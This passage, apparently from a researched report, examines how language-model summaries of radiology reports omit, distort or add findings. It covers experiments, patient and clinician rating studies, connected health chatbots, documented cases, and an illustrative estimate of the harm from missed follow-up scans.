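Some of the altered reports make little medical sense. In the dictionary, "embolus", a clot that has travelled through the bloodstream, can become "atelectasis", a partly collapsed lung. Paschali and colleagues included such edits to imitate dictation errors and test models on unusual input. But a report with 16 replacements may contradict itself, and then no summary can be fully faithful. Edits such as "substantial" to "small" are more realistic, because a radiologist could have written either.

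The removal edits don't test for omissions. When the software deletes a point from the impression, the model never receives it, so a correct summary leaves it out. GPT-5 mini fully reflected these edits in 87% to 90% of cases, which means only that it usually followed the shortened report. Researchers could test for omissions by inserting an incidental finding, such as a 7 mm lung nodule, into a report that didn't have one and counting how many summaries mention it. The Stanford experiment included no insertions.

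The experiment also used only the impression, so it can't show what happens to a cyst or a widened aorta that the radiologist described only in the findings section. Paschali and colleagues say that extending the edits to that section is an important next step. They didn't measure readability either, so a model that copied the impression word for word would have scored perfectly.

The team ran the models between June and November 2025, and newer ones may do better. Belem and colleagues tested several 2026 models, but only for changes in certainty. When paraphrasing single sentences from chest X-ray reports, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 19.0% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 27.4%. Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, 11.1%, although it was also the judge. A different type of classifier ranked the three GPT models in the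 same order, which makes it less likely that the judge simply favoured its own output.

### Certainty wording in unaltered documents

Researchers can also trace details from unaltered reports into their summaries. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 discharge, radiology and pathology documents. Software tagged 9,184 statements in them that used wording such as "no evidence of", "likely" or "cannot exclude". Three models rewrote the documents in plain language for patients, and the researchers checked whether each condition still appeared and, if it did, whether it was stated with the same certainty.

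| Model | Condition still mentioned | Same certainty, if mentioned | Stated as definite, if mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 33.6% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.1% | 37.8% | 42.8% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of statements that kept both the condition and its certainty, which is only 11% to 18%.

These figures almost certainly exaggerate the problem. The software looked for the original term, a close variant or a phrase that a medical dictionary links to it. If a model turned "no pneumonia" into "your lungs look healthy", the software could record the condition as missing even though the patient had received the message. About 35% of the tagged statements were negations like this one. The tags also contained errors; two authors checked 891 and found 82% correct.

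The same models kept 50% to 55% of the conditions when summarizing the documents for clinicians. Du and colleagues conclude that writing for patients leads models to remove more content. That is plausible, but plain language also replaces more terms, which makes matches harder for software to find.

The 2% to 5% that Belem and colleagues found for whole findings sections is far lower, but it includes sentences without hedges, and their judge compared meanings instead of searching for terms. Du and colleagues also set their models to choose the most likely next word every time, a setting that raised distortion by 9% to 20% when Belem and colleagues tried it. Belem and colleagues also found that most models made uncertain radiology sentences more certain in 25% to 30% of cases, which may be the most relevant figure for a hedged finding.

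Du and colleagues also explicitly told the models to preserve uncertain statements. In the versions for patients, this raised the share of mentioned conditions that kept the same certainty as in the report by 7 to 10 percentage points, to between 43% and 48%. When asked directly how certain a statement was, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct level out of five for 78% of 500 short extracts, so the problem isn't simply that models fail to understand hedges.

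A method that relies less on matching terms would be to check which questions a reader can no longer answer from the summary. *InfoLossQA* (2024) uses question-and-answer pairs to describe what GPT-4 lost when it simplified abstracts of medical trials. For a scan report, the questions could include "How big is the nodule?" and "When should I have another scan?", which would cover the two details that the Stanford judge's form leaves out.

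### Why these rates are higher than clinicians' error rates

GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate of 28% to 30% is about four times the 7.2% rate that Alabed and colleagues calculated for all errors in clinician reviews. Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as an error. The Stanford judge could mark a summary as unfaithful for changing the severity of one finding, or as containing a hallucination for adding one recommendation. Clinicians often give a whole text a single score and may forgive small faults. In the study by Garg and colleagues, for example, radiologists rated 97% of simplified reports accurate, although 39% lacked a minor incidental finding.

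A stricter standard can greatly change the rate of reported problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written notes of medical appointments, cites a review of real notes in which 27.8% to 96.5% had a reportable problem, depending on the standard.

The Stanford team also used reports that were hard to summarize. Its MRI dataset contained the 5,000 reports with the longest impressions, which averaged 149 words. The odds of a faithful summary were 4.6 times higher for the chest CT reports than for the MRI reports. The planted edits made all the reports harder to summarize.

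Clinician reviews may also miss errors. Researchers can measure how well a checking method works by planting errors in the finished text instead of the source. *PlainQAFact* (2025) tested automatic fact checks this way, swapping medical terms in plain-language summaries. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found that a model grader often gave an answer to a health question the same score after they planted one error in it.

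Even these tests may make a checker look better than it is, because planted errors tend to be more obvious than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a model judge scored 0.94 on false statements constructed by the researchers, but 0.83 on ones curated by physicians. The constructed notes were also simpler, with about one missing fact each, compared with two in real notes.

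## Why patients do not notice what is missing

A patient who reads only the plain version of a report can't question what it leaves out. In the invented 50-word summary of the chest CT, the woman reads that the spot in her lung "probably came from an old infection". If she can't remember having one, she may ask her doctor about it. But the summary omits her widened aorta, and nothing in the text would prompt her to ask about that.

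Patients can notice that a finding is missing if they expected to read about it. Someone who had a scan for a suspected blood clot will wonder why the summary doesn't mention the clot, and someone whose last scan showed a nodule may look for it in the next report. Patients don't expect a new incidental finding, because it has nothing to do with the reason for the scan and they have never heard of it. Omissions are also harder to see in prose than in a table. An empty row in a table of blood results is easy to see, but a paragraph can read just as smoothly with three findings as with four.

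False statements often go unnoticed too, since few patients can tell whether a plausible explanation came from the radiologist or the chatbot. But a false statement stays on the page, where a doctor or relative may later correct it. Distorted findings are easier to catch than missing ones but harder to catch than false statements. A patient who reads about a "tiny spot" doesn't know that the radiologist measured it at 7 mm, but can ask how big it is.

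### The Munich trial

Prucker, Bressem and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial in cancer patients, *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification*, in Munich in April and May 2025. They enrolled 200 adults who were having routine CT scans to check on their cancer, and alternately assigned them the standard report or a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A radiologist had to review every simplified version.

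The median reading time fell from seven minutes with standard reports to two with simplified ones. Patients also rated their reports on nine seven-point scales, and those with simplified versions gave much better ratings. The odds ratio for comprehension was 13.3, which means that if half of the patients with standard reports had rated their comprehension as good, about 93% of those with simplified reports would have done so.

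*LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports* (Yee) reports odds ratios of 42.2 for readability and 20.6 for clarity, but only 5.5 for usefulness, all based on patients' own ratings. The researchers did not test patients' understanding, so the trial provides strong evidence that the simplified reports felt easier to read, but much weaker evidence that patients learned more from them. Patients and staff also knew who got which version, which could have influenced the ratings.

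Radiologists assessed the errors in the simplified reports separately:

| Type of error | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Omission | 2% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Inappropriate addition | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The rate of severe errors is easy to misread in accounts of the trial. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) gives the rates of factual errors and omissions and adds, "4% of which were severe in both cases". The 4% is a share of all the simplified reports, though the wording could suggest that only one error in 25 was severe. It applies once to factual errors and again to omissions. With 100 simplified reports, four of the six factual errors and four of the seven omissions were severe. Between four and eight reports had at least one severe error, depending on how many had both kinds.

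The patients read versions that radiologists had reviewed and corrected, so their high ratings can't show whether they would have noticed the seven omissions or been harmed by them. Even if patients had read the uncorrected versions, an average rating would be a poor way to detect omissions. If all seven affected patients had noticed and given the lowest score of 1 instead of the highest score of 7, the average for the group of 100 would have fallen by only 0.42 points.

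### Patients and clinicians rating the same text

If patients could sense omissions, they should give lower ratings to summaries that clinicians consider incomplete. The best data come from studies in which both groups judged the same summaries.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, researchers in Colorado used GPT-4 in October 2023 to summarize 30 reports on scans of the brain, neck and spine. Their prompt asked for 100 to 175 words and told the model to include potential abnormalities "rather than omitting them". Four patients and four neuroradiologists each evaluated all 30 summaries.

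The patients felt confident that they understood the summary in 98% of their responses, compared with 26% for the original reports, and were satisfied with the level of detail in 98%. The radiologists said in 18% of their responses that the summary underemphasized a significant finding, in 12% that it overemphasized a minor one, and in 5% that it lacked relevant information. The underemphasized findings included blocked arteries and compressed nerve roots. In one summary, GPT-4 described a brain volume at the 6th percentile, smaller than in about 94% of comparable people, as "a bit below average".

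The raw counts show that patients were confident about the faulty summaries, which these percentages alone don't establish. The radiologists reported underemphasis 22 times. Four radiologists reviewed each summary, so those reports must have concerned at least six summaries, which patients read about 24 times in total. Patients gave only two less-than-confident responses in the whole study, so they must have felt confident in nearly all of their readings of summaries that at least one radiologist thought played down something important.

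The patients also had the original reports, clearly labelled, so they could have compared the two. When the researchers asked how the summaries could be better, the patients suggested a more professional tone, more specific advice about follow-up, and more explanation of medical terms. Missing findings were not among the themes. The evidence is thin because there were only four patients, all volunteers from the hospital's advisory council, but they were probably better than most patients at reading medical text.

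*Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, published in November 2026, describes a much larger study at two hospitals in Milan. In February 2024, researchers had GPT-4 simplify ten mammography and ultrasound reports with the prompt "This is a medical report. Could you simplify it using 50 words?" The reports covered the first five categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging on which 1 means normal and 5 means cancer is very likely.

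The 314 participants, nearly all women, compared each simplified version with the radiologist's original without knowing which was which. They preferred the simplified version in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations. Twenty physicians, who knew which version was simplified, called the simplified versions potentially misleading in 10.5% of their evaluations and rated them less than "correct" in 28%. The physicians found no major errors, such as leaving out which breast was affected or misreporting the BI-RADS category.

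The patients' preference for the simplified version hardly varied with the seriousness of the report. They chose it in 64.8% of evaluations for category 1 and 62.4% for category 5. A normal mammogram is easy to describe in 50 words, while a suspicious one usually has more details that a model could lose, such as the size, shape and position of a mass. If patients had minded such losses, their preference should have fallen more in the higher categories. But the researchers asked them only about simplicity, comprehensibility and empathy, so they may have noticed a missing detail and still preferred the clearer text.

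The physicians made a similar trade-off. They preferred the original for themselves in 74% of evaluations but thought the simplified version was better for patients in 81%. Clinicians therefore don't always object to a loss of detail, but they know what the patient isn't getting.

*Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* makes a more direct comparison, because both versions were in plain language. Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, and professionals each simplified reports on older patients. Patient representatives preferred the model's versions on every measure. Both expert reviewers rated the human versions more complete and attributed the difference to clinical details the model had left out, although one of them still preferred the model's versions overall. The same omissions may have made the model's versions more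 attractive to patients, since shorter text is easier to read.

### Reports with incidental findings

Two studies used reports with incidental findings, the kind of information whose absence patients are least likely to notice. One was a survey about lung cancer screening by Juan Serna, Jae Ho Sohn and others at the University of California, San Francisco. They recruited 1,815 US adults online in July 2025, according to *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. Each participant read three real CT reports with identifying details removed. One scan was clear, one showed no lung cancer but had complex incidental findings, and one was suspicious for cancer. After each report, participants answered questions, read a ChatGPT summary that a radiologist had checked, and answered questions again.

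Comprehension improved for all three reports. Most participants had already understood the main finding of the clear scan from the original. The gains were larger for the other two reports, especially on the question of what should happen next. Many participants had got that question wrong at first, and some still did after reading the summary. In optional comments, participants most often asked for clearer guidance on the next step and its urgency.

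The summaries also lowered anxiety for all three reports, and more participants said they would wait for a scheduled appointment instead of contacting their doctor the same day. This shift toward waiting was largest for the report with incidental findings. If the summary is complete, that is a good result, because the patient avoids a worried phone call and the doctor still explains the findings later. But a summary that left out the incidental findings would probably also make people calm and willing to wait, so neither effect shows that a summary is complete.

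The survey has two other limits as a guide to what patients would notice. Participants had a chance to spot missing findings because they all read the original first, but someone who reads only the summary would not. No group read the original twice, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same information again.

According to Sohn Lab's *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs*, people with lower English and health literacy benefited most from plain versions of radiology reports. They would also find it hardest to check those versions against the originals, so an undetected omission is likely to be a bigger problem for them than for readers who can follow the radiologist's text.

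The other study, *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (Horr, Walther and colleagues, 2026), took place in Kiel, Germany, between June and December 2025. The researchers wrote a fictional brain MRI report whose main finding was a probable meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. The report's incidental findings were a fluid-filled cyst, signs of an old stroke, mild changes in the small blood vessels, and a thickened sinus lining.

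The researchers randomly gave 100 adults in a radiology waiting room either this report or a version simplified by GPT-4o, without mentioning that AI had been involved. Readers of the simplified version gave it far higher ratings:

| Average rating out of 5 | Original report | Simplified report |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 2.17 | 4.00 |
| Tone and trust | 2.83 | 4.03 |
| Usability | 2.49 | 4.05 |
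| Overall impression | 2.05 | 4.21 |

The overall impression included how well informed the readers felt. But Horr and colleagues did not ask them to name any findings, so the study does not show how many readers knew about the old stroke. Of the incidental findings, the stroke is probably the one a doctor would most want to follow up, for example by checking the patient's blood pressure. If GPT-4o had left it out, the ratings might have been just as high.

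The readers also trusted statements that the radiologist had not made. GPT-4o attributed the patient's headache to the meningioma, described the blood supply to the brain as normal, and interpreted the thickened sinus lining as mild chronic inflammation. The original report established none of these, but two experienced radiologists had approved the simplified text. Horr and colleagues warn that readers may trust a text more just because it is easy to read.

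The readers had no way to recognize the additions as unsupported, so while reading they were no better protected against them than against omissions. But an addition would be easier to correct later, because a patient who believes that the meningioma causes the headaches will probably mention this to a doctor, while a patient who has never heard of the old stroke can't bring it up.

### Felt and tested understanding

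Most of these results concern how well readers think they have understood a text. Questions with right and wrong answers test how well they actually understood it. The two can differ widely, and omissions are likely to widen the gap because they make a text shorter and simpler while removing information.

People nearly always feel they understand a medical report better after it has been simplified. *LLMs simplify radiology reports for patients*, an account of the meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues, gives pooled ratings of understanding of 2.16 out of 5 for original reports and 4.04 for simplified ones. Scores on comprehension tests usually improve too, but the size of the improvement varies greatly between studies.

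The smallest gain was in another trial with a brain MRI report. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 online participants to read either the original report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers used the prompt "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?", which is close to what a patient might type. On a 7-point quiz, readers of the original averaged 5.61 and readers of the simplified version averaged 5.78, a difference of about one correct answer for every six readers.

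The participants may partly explain why this difference was small. More than 80% had a university degree, and readers of the original already answered about 80% of the questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. Participants may also have read carelessly, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. They received only 25 cents each, and nearly three-quarters scored below "adequate" on a standard health-reading test, which is surprising in such an educated group.

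Alarifi and colleagues also found that anxiety was the same in both groups, and that people who understood the report better were slightly more anxious. The correlation was weak (0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and participants were not reading about their own scans. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a calm reader has understood the report.

*Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* found a much larger gain. Researchers in Mainz, Germany, randomly assigned 576 patients without medical training to read one of five documents, either the original or a version simplified by GPT-4 in late 2024. Patients rated the simplified versions clearer and more useful, and those who read them did better on five multiple-choice questions about the content. For the MRI report, 80.3% of answers were correct with the simplified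 version, compared with 53.7% with the original.

The Mainz quiz measured how well patients understand a complete simplification, which is a best case. The researchers had GPT-4 simplify each document ten times, compared the results with a checklist of the original's contents, and chose a version that contained everything. They found no omissions in any of the 50 texts. The quiz could have revealed the effect of an omission, because it used the same questions for the original and simplified versions. If GPT-4 had dropped a finding that came up in the quiz, readers of the simplified version could only have guessed the answer.

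The Colorado study is the most useful for comparing the two kinds of understanding because it measured both in the same patients. After reading the summary, patients felt confident in 98% of responses, but the main point they named matched the radiologist's in only 74%. So in at least 24% of responses, the patient was confident but had missed the main point. The summary brought the patient's answer closer to the radiologist's in 23% of cases and moved it further away, or made it less detailed, in 6%.

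| Study | Measure | Type | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabed and colleagues, pooled | Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | Felt | 2.16 | 4.04 |
| Colorado study | Confident of understanding | Felt | 26% | 98% |
| Colorado study | Named the radiologist's main point | Tested | 60% | 74% |
| Mainz study, MRI report | Correct answers | Tested | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| Alarifi and colleagues | Quiz score, out of 7 | Tested | 5.61 | 5.78 |

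Asking patients to name the main point is also unlikely to reveal omissions in a summary. A patient could answer correctly without knowing about any incidental finding, since the main point is usually the answer to the doctor's original question.

At least one project on incidental findings has also measured only how well patients thought they understood. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a review of how doctors explain test results, describes the project, which gave a fact sheet to 101 patients with small lung nodules. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.2 to 8.1 out of 10, and 84 of them said they were less anxious. The review classes this as perceived understanding because nobody checked what the patients had learned. These patients at least knew that they had a nodule. Someone whose summary omitted it might also report good understanding, because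 they would be rating their understanding of only what the summary included.

Even a study that tests understanding may not show what patients miss. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) describes a clinical study with 800 participants in which patients given simplified reports showed improvements in both perceived and tested comprehension. It also lists missing anatomical details among the remaining problems. Average comprehension can therefore improve while some patients lose a detail that matters.

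### Testing whether readers notice an omission

No published study appears to have tested whether patients notice when a finding is removed from a plain-language report. The claim that they do not notice is therefore based on reasoning and indirect evidence, such as the confidence of the Colorado patients.

The Royal Marsden study by Ribeiro and colleagues comes closest to testing whether patients notice omissions. Radiologists commented nine times that a simplified cancer report was missing information, and patient representatives did so once. But the radiologists completed 360 readings and the representatives only 120, so the rates were 2.5% and 0.8%. The representatives' reports had also been preselected for factual correctness, so they may have had fewer omissions. With so few comments, the remaining difference could be chance.

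The representatives could see the original reports and had experience of cancer imaging research, so they were better able to spot an omission than most patients would be. Many patients may not look at the original. In the Colorado study, patients wanted only the summary in 26% of responses, and both the summary and the original in 67%.

Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment that uses the invented chest CT report and randomly assigns readers to three groups. One group would read the faithful plain version, another would read the same text without the nodule and the repeat scan, and the third would read the incomplete text alongside the radiologist's original. All readers would rate how well informed they felt, then say what they planned to do next, and finally answer whether anything seemed to be missing. That question has to come last because asking it earlier would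 make readers suspicious.

Readers who saw only the incomplete text could not know about the repeat scan, so testing them on it would reveal little. It would be more useful to ask whether they felt less well informed than readers of the faithful version. If the two groups gave similar ratings, that would be good evidence that patient satisfaction can't be used to detect omissions. The third group would show how much the original protects readers.

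Such a study could be small. If 5% of readers noticed the omission without the original and 25% noticed with it, about 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the report would be fictional, the researchers could leave out the nodule without putting anyone at risk. They could also vary the omitted finding, since readers might notice a missing answer about the blood clot far more often than a missing nodule.

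## Everyday use, and the cost of an incidental finding the patient never hears about

About one American adult in five now uses AI to make sense of medical results. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 19% had used AI in the past year to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a similar figure, 20%, for lab results alone, from a June survey of 3,488 adults. Neither gives a separate figure for scan reports. The higher figure in the headline of Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI to decode their medical results* covers all kinds of health questions.

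Fewer people share the documents themselves. In the KFF survey, 13% of adults, or roughly 35 million people, had entered personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, into an AI tool. Among those who used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a clinician.

Pew found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over, whose scans show far more incidental findings. The gap in use may be closing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

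Many people who ask AI about their health never see a doctor about it. In the KFF survey, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a clinician about it. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked and 21% had asked without following up, so more than half of the young users did not see a clinician. Some of them had trivial questions and didn't need a doctor. But a patient who reads an incomplete summary and doesn't follow up has lost the best chance of learning what it left out.

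Nearly half of the physicians who responded to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* said they would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results.

### Chatbots that connect to medical records

Until recently, a patient had to copy a report into the chatbot. KFF Health News describes a patient who uploaded a screenshot of his hospital lab results to ChatGPT. The models tested by Shang and colleagues often misread values in screenshots. Several companies now let the chatbot fetch the record directly.

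OpenAI offered ChatGPT's health feature to a limited group in January 2026 and began opening it to adult users in the United States on 23 July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can connect records from supported hospital systems and data from Apple's health app, including on the free plan. OpenAI reported that 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health each week in its January announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, and raised the figure to more than 300 million in July. Both figures cover every kind of health question.

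The Associated Press reports that Anthropic offers similar features to some users of its Claude chatbot. Healthcare Dive lists Microsoft and Amazon among the companies with health chatbots, which typically connect to records. *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that Epic, which makes medical record software, has built an assistant into its product.

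Connecting a chatbot directly to a patient's medical records could prevent some omissions. If a patient pastes only the impression, the model doesn't get the findings section, whereas a connected chatbot may receive the whole report and earlier ones for comparison. But it still has to select what to mention, from years of records instead of one page. Danielle Bitterman, who leads data science and AI work at Mass General Brigham, warns in The New York Times' *People are uploading their medical records to AI chatbots* (2025) that chatbots can give generic answers even when they have a patient's details.

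According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users who connect their medical records can select a lab result and get an explanation without typing a prompt, and ChatGPT may send an update when new records arrive. OpenAI, not the patient, then sets the model's task, much as a hospital does with a fixed prompt, so the company could test the feature in advance.

OpenAI's published claims about accuracy are general, and its announcement gives no figure for how often an explanation drops a finding. The company describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", acknowledges that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes", and tells users to check important details against the original source. It says that hundreds of physicians help write its test cases, which assess completeness among other qualities, and that its July models beat their predecessors on a test of difficult health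 tasks. Anthropic told Scientific American that Claude is for "helping people prepare for conversations with their doctors, not replacing them." Neither company's disclaimer would help a patient who prepares from an incomplete list of findings.

### Documented cases

The clearest published case of a chatbot misleading a patient about a result involves blood tests. Mollie Kerr, a 26-year-old New Yorker living in London, told The New York Times that she had pasted a full report showing hormone imbalances into ChatGPT because she was too frightened to wait for her doctor. The chatbot listed several possible conditions but said the results "most likely" pointed to a pituitary tumour or a rare condition linked to such tumours, an explanation the report did not contain. Her doctor agreed that an MRI was worth doing, and it showed no tumour.

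HEAL Security's *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral*, a repost of an article in The Atlantic, describes a second case, in which the test result itself caused the initial alarm. George Mallon, a 46-year-old in Liverpool, learned from preliminary blood results that he might have blood cancer, and spent hours a day for nearly two weeks discussing it with ChatGPT. Further tests ruled cancer out, but he kept returning to the chatbot with new worries.

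Uploading records has also helped people. Elliot Royce, 63, gave ChatGPT five years of records, including details of a heart condition. When a test suggested a partly blocked artery, his doctor favoured monitoring. On ChatGPT's advice, Royce pressed for a more invasive test, which revealed an 85% blockage. Doctors treated it with a stent.

Better-known cases of harm involve general medical advice. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old Irish father whom ChatGPT reassured about a sore throat months before doctors diagnosed late-stage cancer of the oesophagus. Michigan Public (2026) describes a 60-year-old man who took sodium bromide after asking ChatGPT how to cut down on salt, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1426* concerns Joseph Neal Riley, who reportedly put off leukaemia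 treatment for about a year after Perplexity, an AI search engine, misstated medical research. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over advice that he says delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*. These cases show that people act on what chatbots tell them, but they provide no evidence about simplification, because the chatbots were answering questions about symptoms, diet or research, not rewriting a clinician's report.

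No published case appears to describe a patient harmed because a chatbot dropped a finding from their report, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Kerr could tell her story because the false alarm led to a scan that disproved it. A patient whose chatbot omitted a lung nodule would learn of it only years later, if at all, and would then need both the old report and the old conversation to see that the chatbot had left it out.

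### How much recommended follow-up takes place

Patients miss recommended scans even when no chatbot is involved. Tariq and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 50% of recommended follow-up is performed, and suggest that the difficult language of reports is partly to blame.

A repeat scan depends on several people. In the invented chest CT report, the radiologist recommends another scan in 6 to 12 months. The doctor who ordered the first scan to check for a clot has to read that recommendation, even though there is no clot. That doctor or the family doctor then has to tell the woman and order the scan, and she has to attend it months later, when she feels well. If each of those four steps (reading, telling, ordering, attending) succeeded 84% of the time, only half of the repeat scans would take place (0.84⁴ = 0.50), even if no one was especially careless.

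The 50% figure for missing follow-ups overstates the number of mistakes. A doctor may find an older scan on which the nodule looks the same and cancel the follow-up. Some patients decline or are too ill to benefit, and some have the scan at another hospital. The figure also combines patients who never heard about the recommendation with those who heard but didn't go. Only patients who never heard could gain from a better plain-language version.

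Automatic release of reports, as in England, is meant to protect that group, but it works only if patients can find the recommendation in the text. They may miss it among the jargon of the original report, and they cannot find it in a summary that omits it. Hospitals can also keep a list of recommended scans and contact patients who miss theirs. Staff would compile the list from the original reports, so an omission in a patient's summary would not affect it.

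### What a delayed diagnosis costs

The cost of missing the scan depends on whether the nodule is cancer and, if so, how fast it grows. Radiologists describe growth by the doubling time, T, in which a nodule doubles in volume. Volume rises with the cube of the diameter, so a nodule that starts at diameter d₀ will, after time t, measure

d = d₀ × 2^(t / 3T)

Suppose the woman's 7 mm nodule is a cancer that doubles in volume every 200 days. It will measure 8.6 mm after six months and 10.7 mm after a year, so a repeat scan on schedule would show clear growth. If nobody repeats the scan, the nodule will reach 16 mm after two years and 25 mm after three, perhaps without causing symptoms. With a doubling time of 400 days, the nodule would take twice as long to reach each size, and a year's delay would matter much less.

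A nodule of this size has less than a 2% chance of being cancer, and five-year survival for lung cancer is 55 percentage points lower when the disease is late-stage than when it is early-stage. Even if every missed cancer went from early to late stage, skipping the follow-up would lower average five-year survival by roughly 1.1 points at most (0.02 × 55), or about one extra death within five years for every 90 patients.

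The true figure is probably lower, because another scan done for a different reason may reveal the cancer in time. The 55-point gap also exaggerates the benefit of early diagnosis, because survival is counted from the date of diagnosis (lead-time bias). If two people with identical cancers both die at 70, but doctors find one cancer at 64 and the other at 68, only the first person counts as a five-year survivor.

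### An illustrative estimate

The calculation below illustrates how many people might miss follow-up in this way. It starts with 100,000 simplified scan reports and multiplies that number by three shares: the share of reports with an incidental finding that needs action, the share of those findings that the model drops, and the share of dropped findings that no clinician acts on independently. Most of the inputs are assumptions.

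The middle value for the first share is 7%, the rate of follow-up recommendations that Dhayihi and colleagues found for emergency abdominal scans. The low value, 3%, is close to the rate for MRI of the hand and wrist. The high value, 15%, is a guess for a group of mostly older patients.

No study has measured the second share directly. Tariq and colleagues compared two models on 100 chest CT reports and found missing information in 17% of summaries by LLaMA 13B, a general model from 2023, and in 4% of those by a much smaller model they trained for the task. Those rates include any missing information, important or trivial, and depend on what the reviewers noticed. In one published example, the radiologist recorded calcium in the arteries of the heart, but neither model's summary mentions it. The researchers did not comment on the omission.

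The most reassuring result comes from Garg and colleagues, whose radiologists found that the tool kept every finding needing attention in 100 reports. But if only seven of those reports contained an incidental finding that needed action, the true omission rate for such findings could still be as high as about 35%. The estimate uses omission rates of 1%, 5% and 20%.

The third share has a middle value of 50%, from the follow-up rate that Tariq and colleagues cite, and limits of 20% and 70%. It could be lower than 50% because some doctors acted but the patient didn't attend the follow-up, or higher because some of the completed scans may have happened only because the patient asked. *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that patients now open nearly half of radiology reports before the ordering doctor has seen them, but most of those doctors presumably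 read the report later.

With the middle values, 7,000 of the 100,000 reports contain an incidental finding that needs action. The model drops the finding from 350 of these, and in 175 of those 350 no clinician acts on it. The last column of the table shows how the figure of 175 changes when one share varies between its limits and the other two stay at their middle values.

| Share | Low | Middle | High | People affected |
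|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with an incidental finding that needs action | 3% | 7% | 15% | 75 to 375 |
| Such findings that the model drops | 1% | 5% | 20% | 35 to 700 |
| Dropped findings on which no clinician acts | 20% | 50% | 70% | 70 to 245 |

The total is 6 with all three shares at their lowest and 2,100 with all three at their highest. The share that the model drops is the least certain, with an upper limit 20 times its lower limit, compared with 5 times for the first share and 3.5 times for the third. It is also the easiest to measure, since researchers could plant findings in reports and count how many the model drops.

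Multiplying averages may also understate the total, because models and doctors probably miss the same findings. Both are more likely to miss a nodule mentioned only in the findings section than one listed in the impression with a recommended date for the next scan. Suppose half of the 7,000 findings are listed in the impression with a date, and each has a 1% chance that the model drops it and a 30% chance that no clinician acts on it. If the chances for the other half are 9% and 70%, the averages are still 5% and 50%, but the number of people affected rises from 175 to 231.

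Most of these people would come to no harm. If all 175 had small lung nodules, at most three or four would have cancer, and the upper limit calculated above implies about two extra deaths within five years. A complete summary would not have saved everyone either, since some patients who read about a follow-up scan still don't get one.

### Needless tests and overdiagnosis

A summary that exaggerates a harmless finding does a different kind of harm. The patient may worry for weeks and have an unnecessary scan. Tests can also lead to overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have troubled the patient, such as a very slow-growing cancer in an elderly person. Surgery for such a cancer carries the risks of an operation and brings no benefit, yet the patient will probably believe that the scan saved their life. An extra scan can also show new incidental findings, which lead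 to more tests.

Chatbots can raise false alarms even when no clinician has found anything wrong. In a Washington Post column republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a technology journalist described giving ChatGPT ten years of Apple Watch data and asking it to grade his heart health. ChatGPT gave him an F, but his doctor disagreed and said his risk of a heart attack was very low. False alarms also take up doctors' time. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that he can spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of following a chatbot's advice.

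Added advice may affect many more people than omissions do. In the Stanford experiment, GPT-5 mini hallucinated in 14% to 18% of its summaries of shortened reports, and 45% of the hallucinations that the team classified were unsupported follow-up recommendations. Based on those figures, roughly 7% of summaries, or 7,000 in 100,000, might contain follow-up advice that no radiologist gave. The two figures come from different samples, and much of the advice may only be a suggestion to see a doctor. But if only one in 40 of the patients given such advice had a needless test as a result, that would be 175 people, the same as the middle estimate for omissions.

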